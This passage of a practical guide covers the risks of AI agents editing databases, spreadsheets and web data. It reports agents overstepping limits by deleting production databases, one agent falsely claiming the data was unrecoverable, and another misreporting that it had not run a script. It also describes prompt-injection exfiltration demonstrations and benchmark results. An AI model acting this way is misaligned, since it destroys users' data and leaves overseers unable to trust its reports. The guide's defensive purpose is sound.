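```

If the agent leaves out that line, the database changes all 4,800 customers, and the other 4,560 lose their correct status.

Some software blocks this mistake. Madden explains that Prisma 8 can reject an UPDATE or DELETE that has no condition. This rule does not catch a faulty condition. Suppose the customer number column in `risk_list` is called `customer_no`. The database can't find `customer_id` in that table, so it uses the column of that name from `customers`. Each customer then matches their own number, and as long as `risk_list` contains at least one usable row, all 4,800 records change.

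Warnings are less dependable than blocks. Madden notes that when a database tool rejects a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the rejection, and an agent may use it. In one case he cites, an agent given a request about a single field ended up dropping 87 tables.

#### Transactions and affected-row counts

A transaction groups changes so that the user can still cancel them. The database makes them permanent only when it receives the command COMMIT, and ROLLBACK cancels them. After an UPDATE, the database also reports how many rows it affected. The agent can use the two together:

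1. Start a transaction.
2. Run the update.
3. Compare the affected-row count with the expected 240.
4. Commit if the numbers match. If the database reports 4,800, roll back.

Many tools commit each command automatically unless the user or agent starts a transaction first, so the analyst should ask for one explicitly. Even within a transaction, some databases automatically commit certain commands, including those that delete a table, so a rollback would not bring the table back. The analyst also can't tell from the count whether the agent changed the right 240 customers, but checking several of them before the commit gives some protection against that mistake.

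#### Backups

After a commit, recovery depends on a saved copy of the old values. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would also remove today's orders. An administrator can avoid this by restoring the backup as a separate database and copying back only the status column. Saving the 240 old statuses before the update is easier.

The analyst could also leave the agent's account read-only and send the list to a colleague responsible for customer records. That takes some time, but it suits a change the company makes once a month.

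### Documented deletions in 2025 and 2026

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor at the venture capital firm SaaStr Fund, spent more than 100 hours building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a software development platform. According to SaaStr's first-hand account, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. Lemkin's team had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

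The team had not realised that the development version and the live version used the same database. Lemkin posted that his technology chief had taught him never to touch a production database, but he did not have the technical knowledge to see that the agent was already working in one.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. The Stack (2025) found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but he wrote in a post, which LatestLY (2025) reproduces, that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

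Lemkin fits the description of a non-specialist, although accounts of his background conflict. Fortune calls him a software engineer, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes him as a venture capital investor. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* says his team built its apps without a developer.

Replit has since separated the two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and normally reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who does not understand the warning could still approve a change that deletes data.

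#### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the system behind his online courses, along with two and a half years of students' work. He was using Terraform, which creates and removes cloud systems based on a file listing what exists. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of systems he already had.

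Grigorev asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. When he transferred the old file, the agent loaded it and ran a command that destroyed everything the file listed. The automatic backups visible to him also disappeared. Amazon, which hosted the system, found another copy and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev was a specialist, and he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform. He now keeps backups separate from the tool that can delete the database. Each night, an automatic process restores a backup and counts the rows in one table to check that the copy works.

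#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April, Cursor, an AI coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car.

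Nobody had asked for the deletion. According to Railway, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and found a token on the user's computer that gave it maximum access to the Railway account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system (Jacobs, 2026, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*).

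The founder, Jer Crane, said the backups were in the same storage as the live data and that he had only a three-month-old copy. Railway said it also kept off-site backups for disasters. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It now delays all such deletions by 48 hours so that users can undo them.

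The user was probably a specialist, because Crane runs a software company and Railway (2026) describes the computer as a developer's machine. However, these accounts do not describe Crane's training.

#### A personal web project, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent used a Prisma command that needs a temporary database and wipes it before starting work, but gave it the address of the live database. The command affected all 22 tables, and two were missing afterwards. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. This account rests on the developer's own Reddit post.

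#### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, work that should have affected only test or temporary systems reached live data. Separate databases would have helped Lemkin, and a read-only account would probably have protected the personal website. Neither measure would have been enough for PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, because those agents deleted the systems through the hosting provider without using SQL. So an organisation also needs to keep hosting credentials away from any computer or account the agent can use.

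Only one of the four users was clearly a non-specialist, but this does not mean that non-specialists face less risk. Developers are more likely to have the access needed to delete a whole system, and may be more likely to publish an account of what went wrong. The wholesaler's analyst probably can't delete the company's servers, but she may well be able to change 4,800 customer records.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count excludes sessions that ended safely, so it cannot measure how often deletions happen.

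### Instructions hidden in a stored record

An attacker does not need a login to put text in a company's database. A support form is enough. At the wholesaler, an attack could work as follows:

1. Someone submits a ticket that begins as an ordinary complaint and continues with an instruction to AI agents to copy other customers' contact details into the ticket.
2. The support system saves the ticket in the database.
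3. The analyst asks her agent to summarise recent complaints.
4. The agent follows the instruction in the ticket, looks up the contact details and writes them into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

The risk arises when an agent can access private data, reads text written by outsiders and can send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

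#### The Supabase demonstration

Researchers at General Analysis demonstrated such an attack in 2025. In their scenario, a developer used Cursor with Supabase's MCP connector to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could read. The database had rules limiting which rows each person could see, but Willison explains that they did not apply to the powerful account the agent used.

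In September 2025, Supabase said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It had added a read-only mode, which would stop the agent from writing the data back into a ticket. But an agent in this mode can still read the malicious text and could send data out through another tool, such as email or a web browser. Supabase still considered prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

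Supabase had also added warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands in them. In its tests on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, the warnings reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company then announced plans for a stricter setting for real customer data and for tokens limited to particular tools and data. The vendors' test results for late 2026 suggest that newer models would also resist this kind of attack more often, although an attacker can keep trying by submitting many tickets.

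#### Separating the database from the web

If one agent does the wholesaler's whole job in one session, it has access to both the database, which it needs for the first stage, and the web, which it needs for the third. Even without an email connector, it could leak customer details by opening an attacker's web address with those details written into it.

The analyst can reduce this risk by using two sessions. The first has read-only access to the database but no web access, email or other way to send data out. The second has web access and a list of the 240 business names and website addresses but no connection to the database, so an attacker who hijacks it cannot reach the database. She has to move the list between the sessions herself and disable the unneeded tools in each session's settings, because telling an agent not to use a tool does not remove it.

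She can also ask whether the agent needs to read the tickets. If the ranking uses only the number and category of complaints, the administrator can exclude the column containing the customers' own words, so that any instructions in it never reach the model.

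## Working on spreadsheets and shared office files

Once the analyst moves her query result into an ordinary file, the database's restrictions no longer apply. Anyone who can open an Excel file can usually read everything in it.

A workbook, or spreadsheet file, can contain hidden sheets, comments, links to other files and small programs as well as the cells on the screen. An agent that reads the workbook with code can read a hidden sheet as easily as a visible one, so it may process data that the analyst does not know is there.

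### From opening the workbook to sharing it

#### Open or copy the workbook

Letting the agent edit the original file in a shared folder is riskier than having it work on a copy. Excel normally saves changes to cloud files automatically, so a mistake can reach colleagues within seconds. A copy protects the original, but it can go out of date, and the analyst has to transfer the results back.

A full copy also gives the agent everything in the original. If a hidden sheet lists the company's profit margins, the harness may send them to the model vendor's servers along with the customer list. The analyst can avoid this by pasting only the columns she needs into a new workbook as values, which leaves out the formulas and the other sheets.

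#### Let the agent read linked files

A formula can take a value from another workbook, such as a price list. If the agent works through the analyst's account, it may be able to open that workbook and any others she has access to. It could also pick the wrong one of three files with "final" in their names and produce a wrong result without any warning.

It is safer to copy the necessary files into one folder and limit the agent to that folder. The analyst can also replace the links with their current values, but the figures will then stop updating.

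Links can also disclose information after the work is finished. Excel normally stores in the workbook the location of the linked file and the last values the formulas took from it. A recipient may therefore see some supplier prices even though the analyst never sent the price list.

#### Write formulas or scripts

An ordinary formula is usually safer because the analyst can click on the cell and see it. She may still miss a mistake, as people often do in spreadsheets they build by hand.

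Some formulas contact the web. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide from a security vendor, lists several, including IMAGE, Excel's WEBSERVICE and Google's IMPORTDATA. These formulas have good uses, such as fetching an exchange rate, but the web address in the formula can include the contents of other cells, which the server then receives. Data can leak this way without any attacker. An agent adding delivery areas to the customer list might send 4,800 postcodes to a free web service that the company has never checked.

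Scripts can do more damage, since an Excel macro can change other files on the analyst's computer or send email. According to PromptArmor, Microsoft's Office Scripts and Google's Apps Script run with the user's identity, and some can contact services outside the document. Microsoft Office normally blocks macros in files from the internet, but that does not protect the analyst from a macro her own agent wrote.

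Products differ in what they allow. In February 2026, Anthropic listed macros among the features its Excel add-in did not support. If the analyst needs a macro, she can run it on a copy and save the result as an .xlsx file, which cannot store Excel macros but can still contain formulas that contact the web.

#### Save the result

The analyst should choose the folder and file name herself, because an agent may save the workbook in a folder that many colleagues or an outside contractor can open. Saving under a new name also keeps the original for comparison.

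Cloud storage usually keeps earlier versions of a file, which helps if the agent damages it. But customer records deleted from the current version may remain in earlier ones, which people with editing rights can often still open.

#### Share it

An email attachment is a fixed copy that the analyst cannot take back. With a sharing link, she can withdraw access later, but until then the recipient can also see whatever she or the agent adds to the file. A link to a new file that contains only the finished table avoids most of this problem.

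### A short summary that contains 4,800 customers

Suppose a supplier is planning a promotion and asks how many of the wholesaler's customers may leave in each region. The analyst gives the agent a full export of the customer list and asks for a short summary:

| Region | Customers | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1,450 | 80 |
| Midlands | 1,100 | 45 |
| South | 1,550 | 85 |
| Scotland | 700 | 30 |
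| Total | 4,800 | 240 |

The figures are correct. The agent produced them by putting the export on a sheet named "Data" and building a pivot table from it on a second sheet. A pivot table is a summary that Excel calculates from a longer list. The agent then hid the "Data" sheet to make the workbook look tidy, and the analyst emailed the file.

The supplier can right-click a sheet tab, choose Unhide and read every record.

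Deleting the "Data" sheet before sending the file would not solve the problem, because Excel by default saves a copy of a pivot table's source data in the workbook. If the supplier double-clicks the figure 1,450, Excel opens a new sheet with the records of all customers in the North. Double-clicking the total of 4,800 produces the whole list. The records include every column the agent used as the source, so the supplier may see contact names and credit limits even though the summary shows neither.

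#### How to check the file

The analyst can do most of the checks herself on a copy of the file:

1. Right-click a sheet tab. If Unhide is available, the workbook has at least one hidden sheet.
2. Double-click the total in the summary. If a new sheet of customer records appears, the file contains the source data.
3. In Excel for Windows, open File, Info, Check for Issues and then Inspect Document. This tool looks for hidden sheets, rows and columns, comments and personal details. It also warns about items such as pivot tables, links and macros, but the user has to remove most of these by hand.
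4. Look at the file size. A workbook with only this small table normally takes up tens of kilobytes at most, so a size of several hundred kilobytes suggests that it contains something else.

A file can pass the first two checks and still be unsafe. A script can keep a hidden sheet off the Unhide list, and a setting can turn off the double-click feature without removing the stored data. The analyst can also ask the agent what the file contains, but she should not rely on its answer alone.

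| Item | What it can disclose | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sheet, row or column | Full records, margins, working notes | Unhide it and delete it |
| Pivot table | The records behind the summary | Paste the table as values into a new workbook |
| Comment | Names and internal remarks | Delete it, or use Inspect Document |
| External link | File locations and values from other workbooks | Replace the link with its current value |
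| Formula that contacts the web | Cell contents, sent to another server | Replace the formula with its current value |
| Macro | Passwords or file locations written into the code | Save as .xlsx |

#### How to share the summary safely

The analyst can copy the table and use Paste Special to paste only the values into a blank workbook. The new file has no pivot table, formulas or hidden sheets. The figures will not update, but the supplier does not need them to.

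For a table this small, she could type the figures into the email. She could also send a PDF, but she should check every page because Excel can print the whole workbook instead of the selected sheet. Pasting an Excel chart into a slide can embed the entire workbook in the presentation, so she should paste the chart as a picture.

The best protection is again to export only the data the task needs. If the file contains only customer numbers, regions and risk statuses, a forgotten sheet can't disclose contact names or credit limits. Hiding a sheet or protecting it against editing is not a safe substitute, because the data stays in the file.

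### When a workbook contains text from outside

The supplier example involves no attacker, but a workbook can also contain instructions planted by one. According to PromptArmor, likely sources include imported reference data, suppliers' templates, emails turned into spreadsheet rows, and exports from systems where customers can type free text. An attacker can hide the text from people by making it the same colour as the cell. Office's macro protections do not apply, because the harmful content is only text.

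#### Spreadsheet agents

PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes how researchers extracted confidential data through Anthropic's Excel add-in in a November 2025 demonstration. A user copied industry growth figures into a workbook containing a confidential financial model and asked Claude to compare the two in a visualisation. Hidden instructions in the imported data led Claude to insert an image formula whose web address contained a summary of the confidential figures. When Excel tried to load the image, it sent the summary to the researchers' server.

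Claude asked for permission, but the prompt described the change only as adding a visualisation and did not show the formula. Excel's warning about outside connections did not appear, because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. In some runs, Claude mistook the slow-loading image for an error and replaced it with an ordinary chart, which removed the visible evidence.

Anthropic added a warning that shows the formula. When PromptArmor tested the public version on 24 November, the warning did not always appear and could hide part of the web address. A newer default model resisted the attack much better, but the attack still worked with an older model that users could select.

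PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a nearly identical flaw in a spreadsheet product from the finance company Ramp, whose agent could insert the formula without asking for approval.

OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets allowed more serious harm because its agent could run scripts. In a demonstration in PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, the user imported a sheet containing hidden instructions. The resulting script copied the user's financial model, found a link in it to another workbook, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. The script ran even though the user had turned off automatic edits, and the stop button did not end a script once it had started.

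PromptArmor made the flaw public after receiving only an automated reply from OpenAI. Max, from OpenAI's security team, then wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company's process had missed the report. He said OpenAI had removed the model's ability to write Apps Script code. This is a stronger fix than a warning because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything, but customers lose a feature.

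#### Desktop agents

A desktop agent can work across many files and applications, so a successful attack may reach far more than one workbook. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, a general office agent. Willison explains that Claude Cowork could contact only approved web addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. According to The Decoder, another researcher had reported the underlying weakness before Claude Cowork existed. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was preparing an update.

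Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works with the user's permissions across email, Teams messages and stored files. Its documentation said the agent asks before sending a message, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found an exception for messages to the user's own account. In all five trials, an injected instruction made the agent send such a message, and opening it leaked download links to the user's files. PromptArmor treats this as a design risk because each feature is harmless by itself. Administrators can block downloads from selected storage sites, but staff can then no longer print those files or open them in desktop Word or Excel.

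A separate flaw let attackers get past Copilot Cowork's sandbox. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, a user asked the agent to compare two documents using a skill found online. The skill produced a full report on the inconsistencies, as requested, while its hidden code gave the attacker access to the user's email and files.

Attacks using two other Microsoft flaws may need very little from the user. EchoLeak, which Fortune (2025) describes, let attackers use Microsoft 365 Copilot to get at its user's data. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* describes a "zero-click" flaw in Excel. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Copilot might trigger the Excel flaw by processing a malicious workbook that the user had never opened. Microsoft rated such an attack as unlikely, and there was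 no evidence of one when it released the fix.

| Product | Date | Vendor's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Public June 2025 | Fixed; Microsoft said customers were unaffected | Fortune |
| Claude for Excel | Found November 2025 | Clearer warning and a more resistant default model | PromptArmor |
| Claude Cowork | Public January 2026 | Risk acknowledged, update in preparation | Apostol |
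| Ramp Sheets AI | Reported 19 February 2026 | Fixed 16 March | PromptArmor |
| Excel with Copilot | Public March 2026 | Fixed in the monthly update | TechRadar |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Reported 8 May 2026, public 27 May | Script writing removed | Max |
| Copilot Cowork sandbox | Reported 24 June 2026 | Microsoft confirmed a fix on 19 August | PromptArmor |

The demonstrations show what was possible with particular products on particular dates, but not how often criminals steal data this way. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in these risks because it sells a service that monitors them. Newer models resist prompt injection better than those in most of these tests. The fixes help only staff who have the current version, so an organisation needs to know which add-ons its staff have installed.

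Anthropic advises people to use its Excel add-in only with trusted spreadsheets, and not with untrusted ones such as downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports. Following this advice would rule out much ordinary office work, including the analyst's plan to add notes from 240 websites. A workable compromise is to keep the notes in a separate workbook without customer records, then combine the notes and records by hand after the agent has finished.

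### APEX-Harm: an attacker inside the shared workspace

Each product demonstration follows one prepared attack. The benchmark *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, October 2026) tested many attacks on 12 models under the same conditions. It is the closest available match to the office work in this section.

#### How the test worked

The study used 15 tasks from an existing benchmark written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. A typical task might be to find a figure in a financial model or check a contract. Each simulated workspace had 115 to 328 files, plus email, a calendar and chat.

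The researchers built 180 test cases from these tasks, each with an attack, and ran every model once on each case. They assumed that the attacker could write to folders the user shared, as a colleague or contractor might. The attacker could not open the user's email or read her request, so he needed the agent to get the information or use her access.

The attacks had 24 possible goals. Some involved sending information outside, such as by emailing a file or forwarding a one-time login code. Others involved putting confidential client details in a shared folder where an unauthorised colleague could read them. The researchers measured whether the attack succeeded and scored the requested work separately.

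#### Results

The table gives attack success rates. A range means that the researchers tested two versions of that type of attack.

| Type of attack | Mean of 12 models | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in files or messages | 23% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Script planted with a note telling the agent to run it | 29% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions added while the agent works | 17% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
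| Scripts added while the agent works | 20–25% | 7–13% | 0% | 0% |
| User requests a task script that the attacker has replaced | 81–84% | 13–27% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
| User requests a general script that the attacker supplied | 73% | 3% | 50% | 80% |
| All 180 cases | 41% | 8% | 20% | 28% |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall attack success rates. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored every planted instruction they read, and every successful attack on them came from a script that the user had asked the agent to run. Ignoring planted instructions gave little protection when the user unknowingly made the harmful request.

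Ignoring instructions found in files does not help here, because the user herself told the agent to run the script. The agent has to work out that she does not know what the script contains and would object if she did.

Planted instructions also succeeded more often when they kept the information inside the organisation. GPT-5.6 Terra sent data outside in 3 of 14 cases, but disclosed it through a shared folder or calendar in 12 of 16. Yang and colleagues found that agents often treated this kind of internal sharing as a harmless part of the work. At the wholesaler, a temporary contractor with access to the sales folder could obtain information this way.

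#### Why a non-specialist is likely to request the script

Offices already pass scripts around this way. A former colleague may have written one for the monthly customer report, and the team folder has instructions to run it. The analyst can't read the code, so she judges it by its name, its location and who sent it. An attacker who can write to the folder can give a malicious script a familiar name and put it in the expected location, and may also be able to send it in a chat message.

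She may also think it is safer to give the script to an agent than to run it herself, because she expects the agent to notice a problem. In the tests, agents often did not inspect the script until it was too late. Opus 5 once started a script and began inspecting it at the same time, so it gave its warning after the harm was done.

Some scripts stopped with an error message that prompted the agent for confidential information, such as the user's full request or details of a login email. Agents often treated this as a technical problem and supplied the information.

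#### Correct work alongside an unauthorised action

Yang and colleagues' central finding is that a correct deliverable is not enough evidence that the agent behaved safely. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score for the requested work, 0.877 out of 1, but attacks on it succeeded in 33% of cases.

In one legal task, Opus 5 ran a script that posted an unauthorised link in a chat channel. The script displayed only a message that it was unavailable, so Opus 5 concluded that the script had done nothing. It completed the analysis from the original documents and received full marks. A lawyer who checked every line of the analysis would have found no sign of the chat post.

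Staff may not be able to rely on the agent's account either. In another case, Sonnet 5 ran a script that forwarded a login email, then read the code and recognised it as malicious. In its final answer, it told the user that it had not run the forwarding code, although the script had already sent the email.

An agent can also resist an attack but fail at its assigned work. In one financial task, Opus 5 refused to run a malicious script but scored zero on the analysis. A manager who judged agents only by their finished work would rate this run below the one on the legal task, in which the attack succeeded.

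#### Limits

The 73–84% rates apply only after an attacker has gained access to the workspace, placed a script there and got the user to request it, so they are not estimates of how often this happens in real offices. The workspaces were simulated, and the 15 underlying tasks cover only three professions. The researchers also favoured tasks that models could already do well, which helps explain why so much of the work was correct.

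Small differences between models mean little because some percentages come from only 15 runs. Opus 5's 13% and 27%, for example, are two and four successful attacks. The researchers also ran each case only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary.

The models also differed in reasoning effort, with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 set to their maximum and Astra to a low setting. Astra came across fewer of the planted instructions, which partly explains its low rate for those attacks. All the models ran in the benchmark's own harness, but a vendor's office product may have additional safeguards. The test did not include Opus 5.5.

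### Running a shared script more safely

The analyst does not need to understand code to reduce this risk:

1. Ask the script's owner, in person or by phone, which copy is current. A familiar file name proves little, because anyone who can write to the folder can reuse it.
2. Before allowing the agent to run anything, ask it to explain what the script reads, changes and sends. For most models in APEX-Harm, attacks succeeded least often when the script was readable code.
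3. Ask IT for help if the file is a compiled program, which people and agents cannot easily read, or if the script asks for a login code or other information that the task does not need.
4. Run the script in a session with copies of the necessary files and no access to email, chat, the web or shared folders.

The restricted session gives the most protection because it still works if the agent's explanation is wrong. It takes longer to set up and does not suit scripts that need to send email.

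The analyst may also not need the old script. In APEX-Harm, the agents often completed the task from the original files after the script failed to calculate anything. She could describe the monthly report to the agent and have it rebuild the calculation, then compare one month's result with an earlier report she trusts.

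## Collecting data from websites

For the third stage of her job, the analyst wants a few lines on each of the 240 customers, such as whether the business has closed a branch or changed what it sells. At eight pages per website, the agent has to read 1,920 pages, all written by outsiders who can change them at any time.

### Three ways to collect the data

Web scraping means collecting data from web pages automatically. An agent can do this with a script it writes or a browser it controls. Some data owners offer an official interface, which makes scraping unnecessary.

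#### An official interface

An application programming interface (API) is a service that lets other people's programs request data in a fixed form. Companies House, the UK company register, offers one that covers each company's status and filing history. This data would help the analyst because a company that is closing down is very likely to stop being a customer.

An API is usually the safest choice because the owner decides what to release and sets the limits. Dates and status codes also leave less room for injected instructions than a web page does, although free-text fields can still contain them. The drawback is that few small businesses run an API for their websites.

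#### A script

The agent can write a short script that downloads each page. The script normally accesses the site as an anonymous visitor, because it does not share the browser's logins unless someone copies them into it. Like a macro, it follows the same steps each time.

Some websites build their pages with code that runs in the browser, so a simple script may download a nearly empty page. The script runs with the analyst's permissions on her computer, so without a sandbox it can read her files and may be able to open internal company pages.

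#### A browser

An agent that controls a browser can click buttons, scroll and open menus, so it can read pages that a script cannot. It is slower than a script, and it can still act on other websites while it processes each page. Its access depends mainly on the browser profile, the set of logins, saved passwords and settings that the browser keeps for one user.

| Method | What it can reach | Main drawback |
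|---|---|---|
| Official interface | Data the owner chose to release | Covers only some of the information |
| Script | Public pages, and files on the computer where it runs | Misses some pages and may need extra code packages |
| Browser with a separate profile | Public pages, including those that need clicks | Slow, and the agent can act on what it reads |
| Browser with the employee's profile | All of these pages, plus every site where she is signed in | A hostile page can turn her accounts against her |

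### What a logged-in browser adds

When the analyst signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in her browser to identify her on later visits. An agent using the same browser profile can therefore open her mailbox without her password. If her company uses single sign-on, where one login covers many systems, the agent may also be able to open the customer system and the shared drive.

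Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another. A page on a customer's site cannot read the analyst's email, even if both are open. The agent can read both, so it can copy information from one to the other. Hidden text on the customer's page could contain instructions for the agent to search her mailbox for unpaid invoices and type the results into the site's contact form.

Email access is particularly dangerous because other services send password-reset links and login codes by email. A bank may ask for confirmation before it makes a payment, which could stop the agent from sending money, but the agent could still read the balance and recent transactions if the session is open.

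Sometimes the task needs a login, for example because a customer may show its product range only to registered trade partners. The analyst can then sign in to that one site in a separate browser profile, preferably with an account that can't place orders.

### The procedure

#### 1. Choose the sites

Letting the agent search for each business by name is quick, but the agent may find a different company with a similar name. It is safer to supply the 240 web addresses from the company's own records and tell the agent which kinds of page to read.

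Old web addresses are also a risk, because a business that has closed may have let its address lapse, and anyone can then register it and publish new content there. The analyst's list contains the customers most likely to have closed, so the risk may be higher for her than if her customers were thriving. She can ask the agent to list every address that now leads to a different site.

#### 2. Choose the profile

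The analyst should create a new browser profile that has no saved passwords and does not sync with her usual one. Some company computers sign staff in automatically, so she should open her webmail in the new profile before starting. If the webmail shows her messages without asking for a password, the profile is still signed in.

A separate browser profile protects only what is in the browser. The employee still has to disconnect the database, email and other connectors in the agent's own settings.

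#### 3. Install code packages

A scraping script often uses packages, which are code that other people publish. Letting the agent install any package avoids delays, but it gives unknown code the same access as the script. It is safer to use software that IT has already approved, or the agent's built-in tool for reading web pages.

#### 4. Fetch the pages

A script can request hundreds of pages a minute, compared with the few a person reads, and that many requests could slow a small company's website for its customers. At one page every five seconds, all 1,920 pages take 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is reasonable for a job the analyst can leave running.

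Many sites have a file called robots.txt, where the owner lists the areas that automated programs should not visit. The file does not block anything, so the script has to check it. The analyst should also tell the agent to stop at a login page, an access refusal or a test that checks whether the visitor is human, and to record that site as unread.

The safest arrangement separates downloading from reading. A script downloads the pages without using a model. The analyst then starts an agent session with no web access and has the agent write the notes from the saved text. This works poorly for sites that need a real browser, but she could read a few of those herself.

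#### 5. Store the results

The agent should save the page's address, the date and the supporting sentence with each note. The analyst can then check a note without repeating the search. If the sentence is missing, the agent may have invented the note. She should ask only for facts about the business, because contact pages often include staff names and mobile numbers that the sales team does not need.

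Text saved from a website can still contain injected instructions, as can notes imported into a workbook. An employee who has collected such text should therefore not give the raw pages to another agent that has access to customer records.

### Invented and malicious packages

Public registries let almost anyone publish a package. Scraping scripts are often written in the programming language Python, which has a registry called PyPI. Some packages run code during installation, before the script uses them.

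An invented name can become an attack in four steps:

1. A model writes a script that uses a package with a plausible name, but no such package exists.
2. An attacker notices that models produce this name and publishes a malicious package under it.
3. Another user's agent produces the same name and installs the package.
4. The package runs with that user's rights, so it can search for passwords or customer files.

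Before the second step, the installation fails with an error message and no harm follows. After it, the installation works, so the analyst would see nothing unusual even though she was no longer safe.

Typosquatting relies on a name that resembles a genuine one. For example, an attacker could publish a package whose name swaps two letters in `requests`, a popular Python package for downloading web pages. Lazzaro notes that attackers also use fake reviews to make such packages look legitimate. Zak Cole, a core developer of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said he lost the contents of his crypto wallet after mistakenly installing a malicious extension for Cursor. Cole, not an agent, chose the extension, but the fact that an experienced developer made this mistake suggests that a non-specialist has little chance of spotting a bad package by its name.

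Agents add to the risk because they routinely install packages while doing other work. Randall Degges of the security firm Snyk told Lazzaro that "you as the user are typically much more at risk of malicious packages". Snyk sells security products for developers, and Degges gave no figures, so it remains uncertain how often current agents install an invented or malicious package in office work. Failure rates from older models would be a poor guide, since a newer agent can look up a package before installing it. This is only a partial defence, because the lookup will also find the attacker's package.

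The analyst can ask the agent to write the script without any extra packages, which is often possible for simple pages. If the script needs a package, IT can supply an approved version. Running the script in a sandbox with no credentials or customer files limits the damage a bad package can do.

### How likely is a successful injection?

The analyst's 1,920 pages give an attacker many places to put an instruction. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction and that the agent obeys 5% of those it reads. The chance that any single page causes a successful attack is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005. The chance of at least one success in the whole job is:

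```text
1 − (1 − 0.00005)^1,920 ≈ 0.092
```

This is about 9%, or one job in eleven. Both inputs are invented, and the answer changes greatly with them:

| Share of hostile instructions obeyed | One hostile page in 1,000 | One hostile page in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 62% | 9.2% |

The calculation also assumes that hostile pages are scattered at random and that the agent's responses to them are independent. Real attacks may cluster. If an attacker takes over one site in 1,000 and puts the same text on all eight pages, and the agent responds to that text the same way every time, the chance falls to about 1.2%. The average number of hostile pages is unchanged, but they are on fewer sites.

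#### Test results for browser agents

The vendors' 2026 results suggest that 5% is too high an estimate for the best current browser agents against known attacks. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but an agent that obeyed 2% of such attacks would still have about a 7% chance of the same result. At a 2% rate, the analyst's job would still carry a risk of nearly 4%.

New kinds of attack are a larger uncertainty. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page, much the same task as the analyst's, and gave it access to a file of secrets on the same computer. They hid a command on the page to upload the file. An ordinary command of this kind succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, on which it succeeded in 26%.

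The researchers then added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified the upload, which raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% across all the models. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but rewording the forged reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

These models are now old, but the results show that a model can score almost perfectly against one style of attack and fail badly against another. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded almost 100% of the time against models with excellent benchmark scores. The 50% row in the table is therefore relevant even to a good product, although ordinary tests would place it in one of the first two rows.

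#### Reducing the damage

The analyst has little influence over how many pages are hostile, and she can't retrain the model. She can control what happens if an attack succeeds. In each of the arrangements below, the agent reads the same 1,920 pages, so under the same assumptions the 9% chance does not change:

| Arrangement | Worst likely result of a successful injection |
|---|---|
| Her usual browser, signed in to email and the customer system | The agent sends emails as her and leaks customer records |
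| Separate profile, with the database still connected | The agent reads customer records and sends them out in a web address |
| Separate profile, no connectors, a list of 240 names and addresses | The agent leaks the list of at-risk customers |
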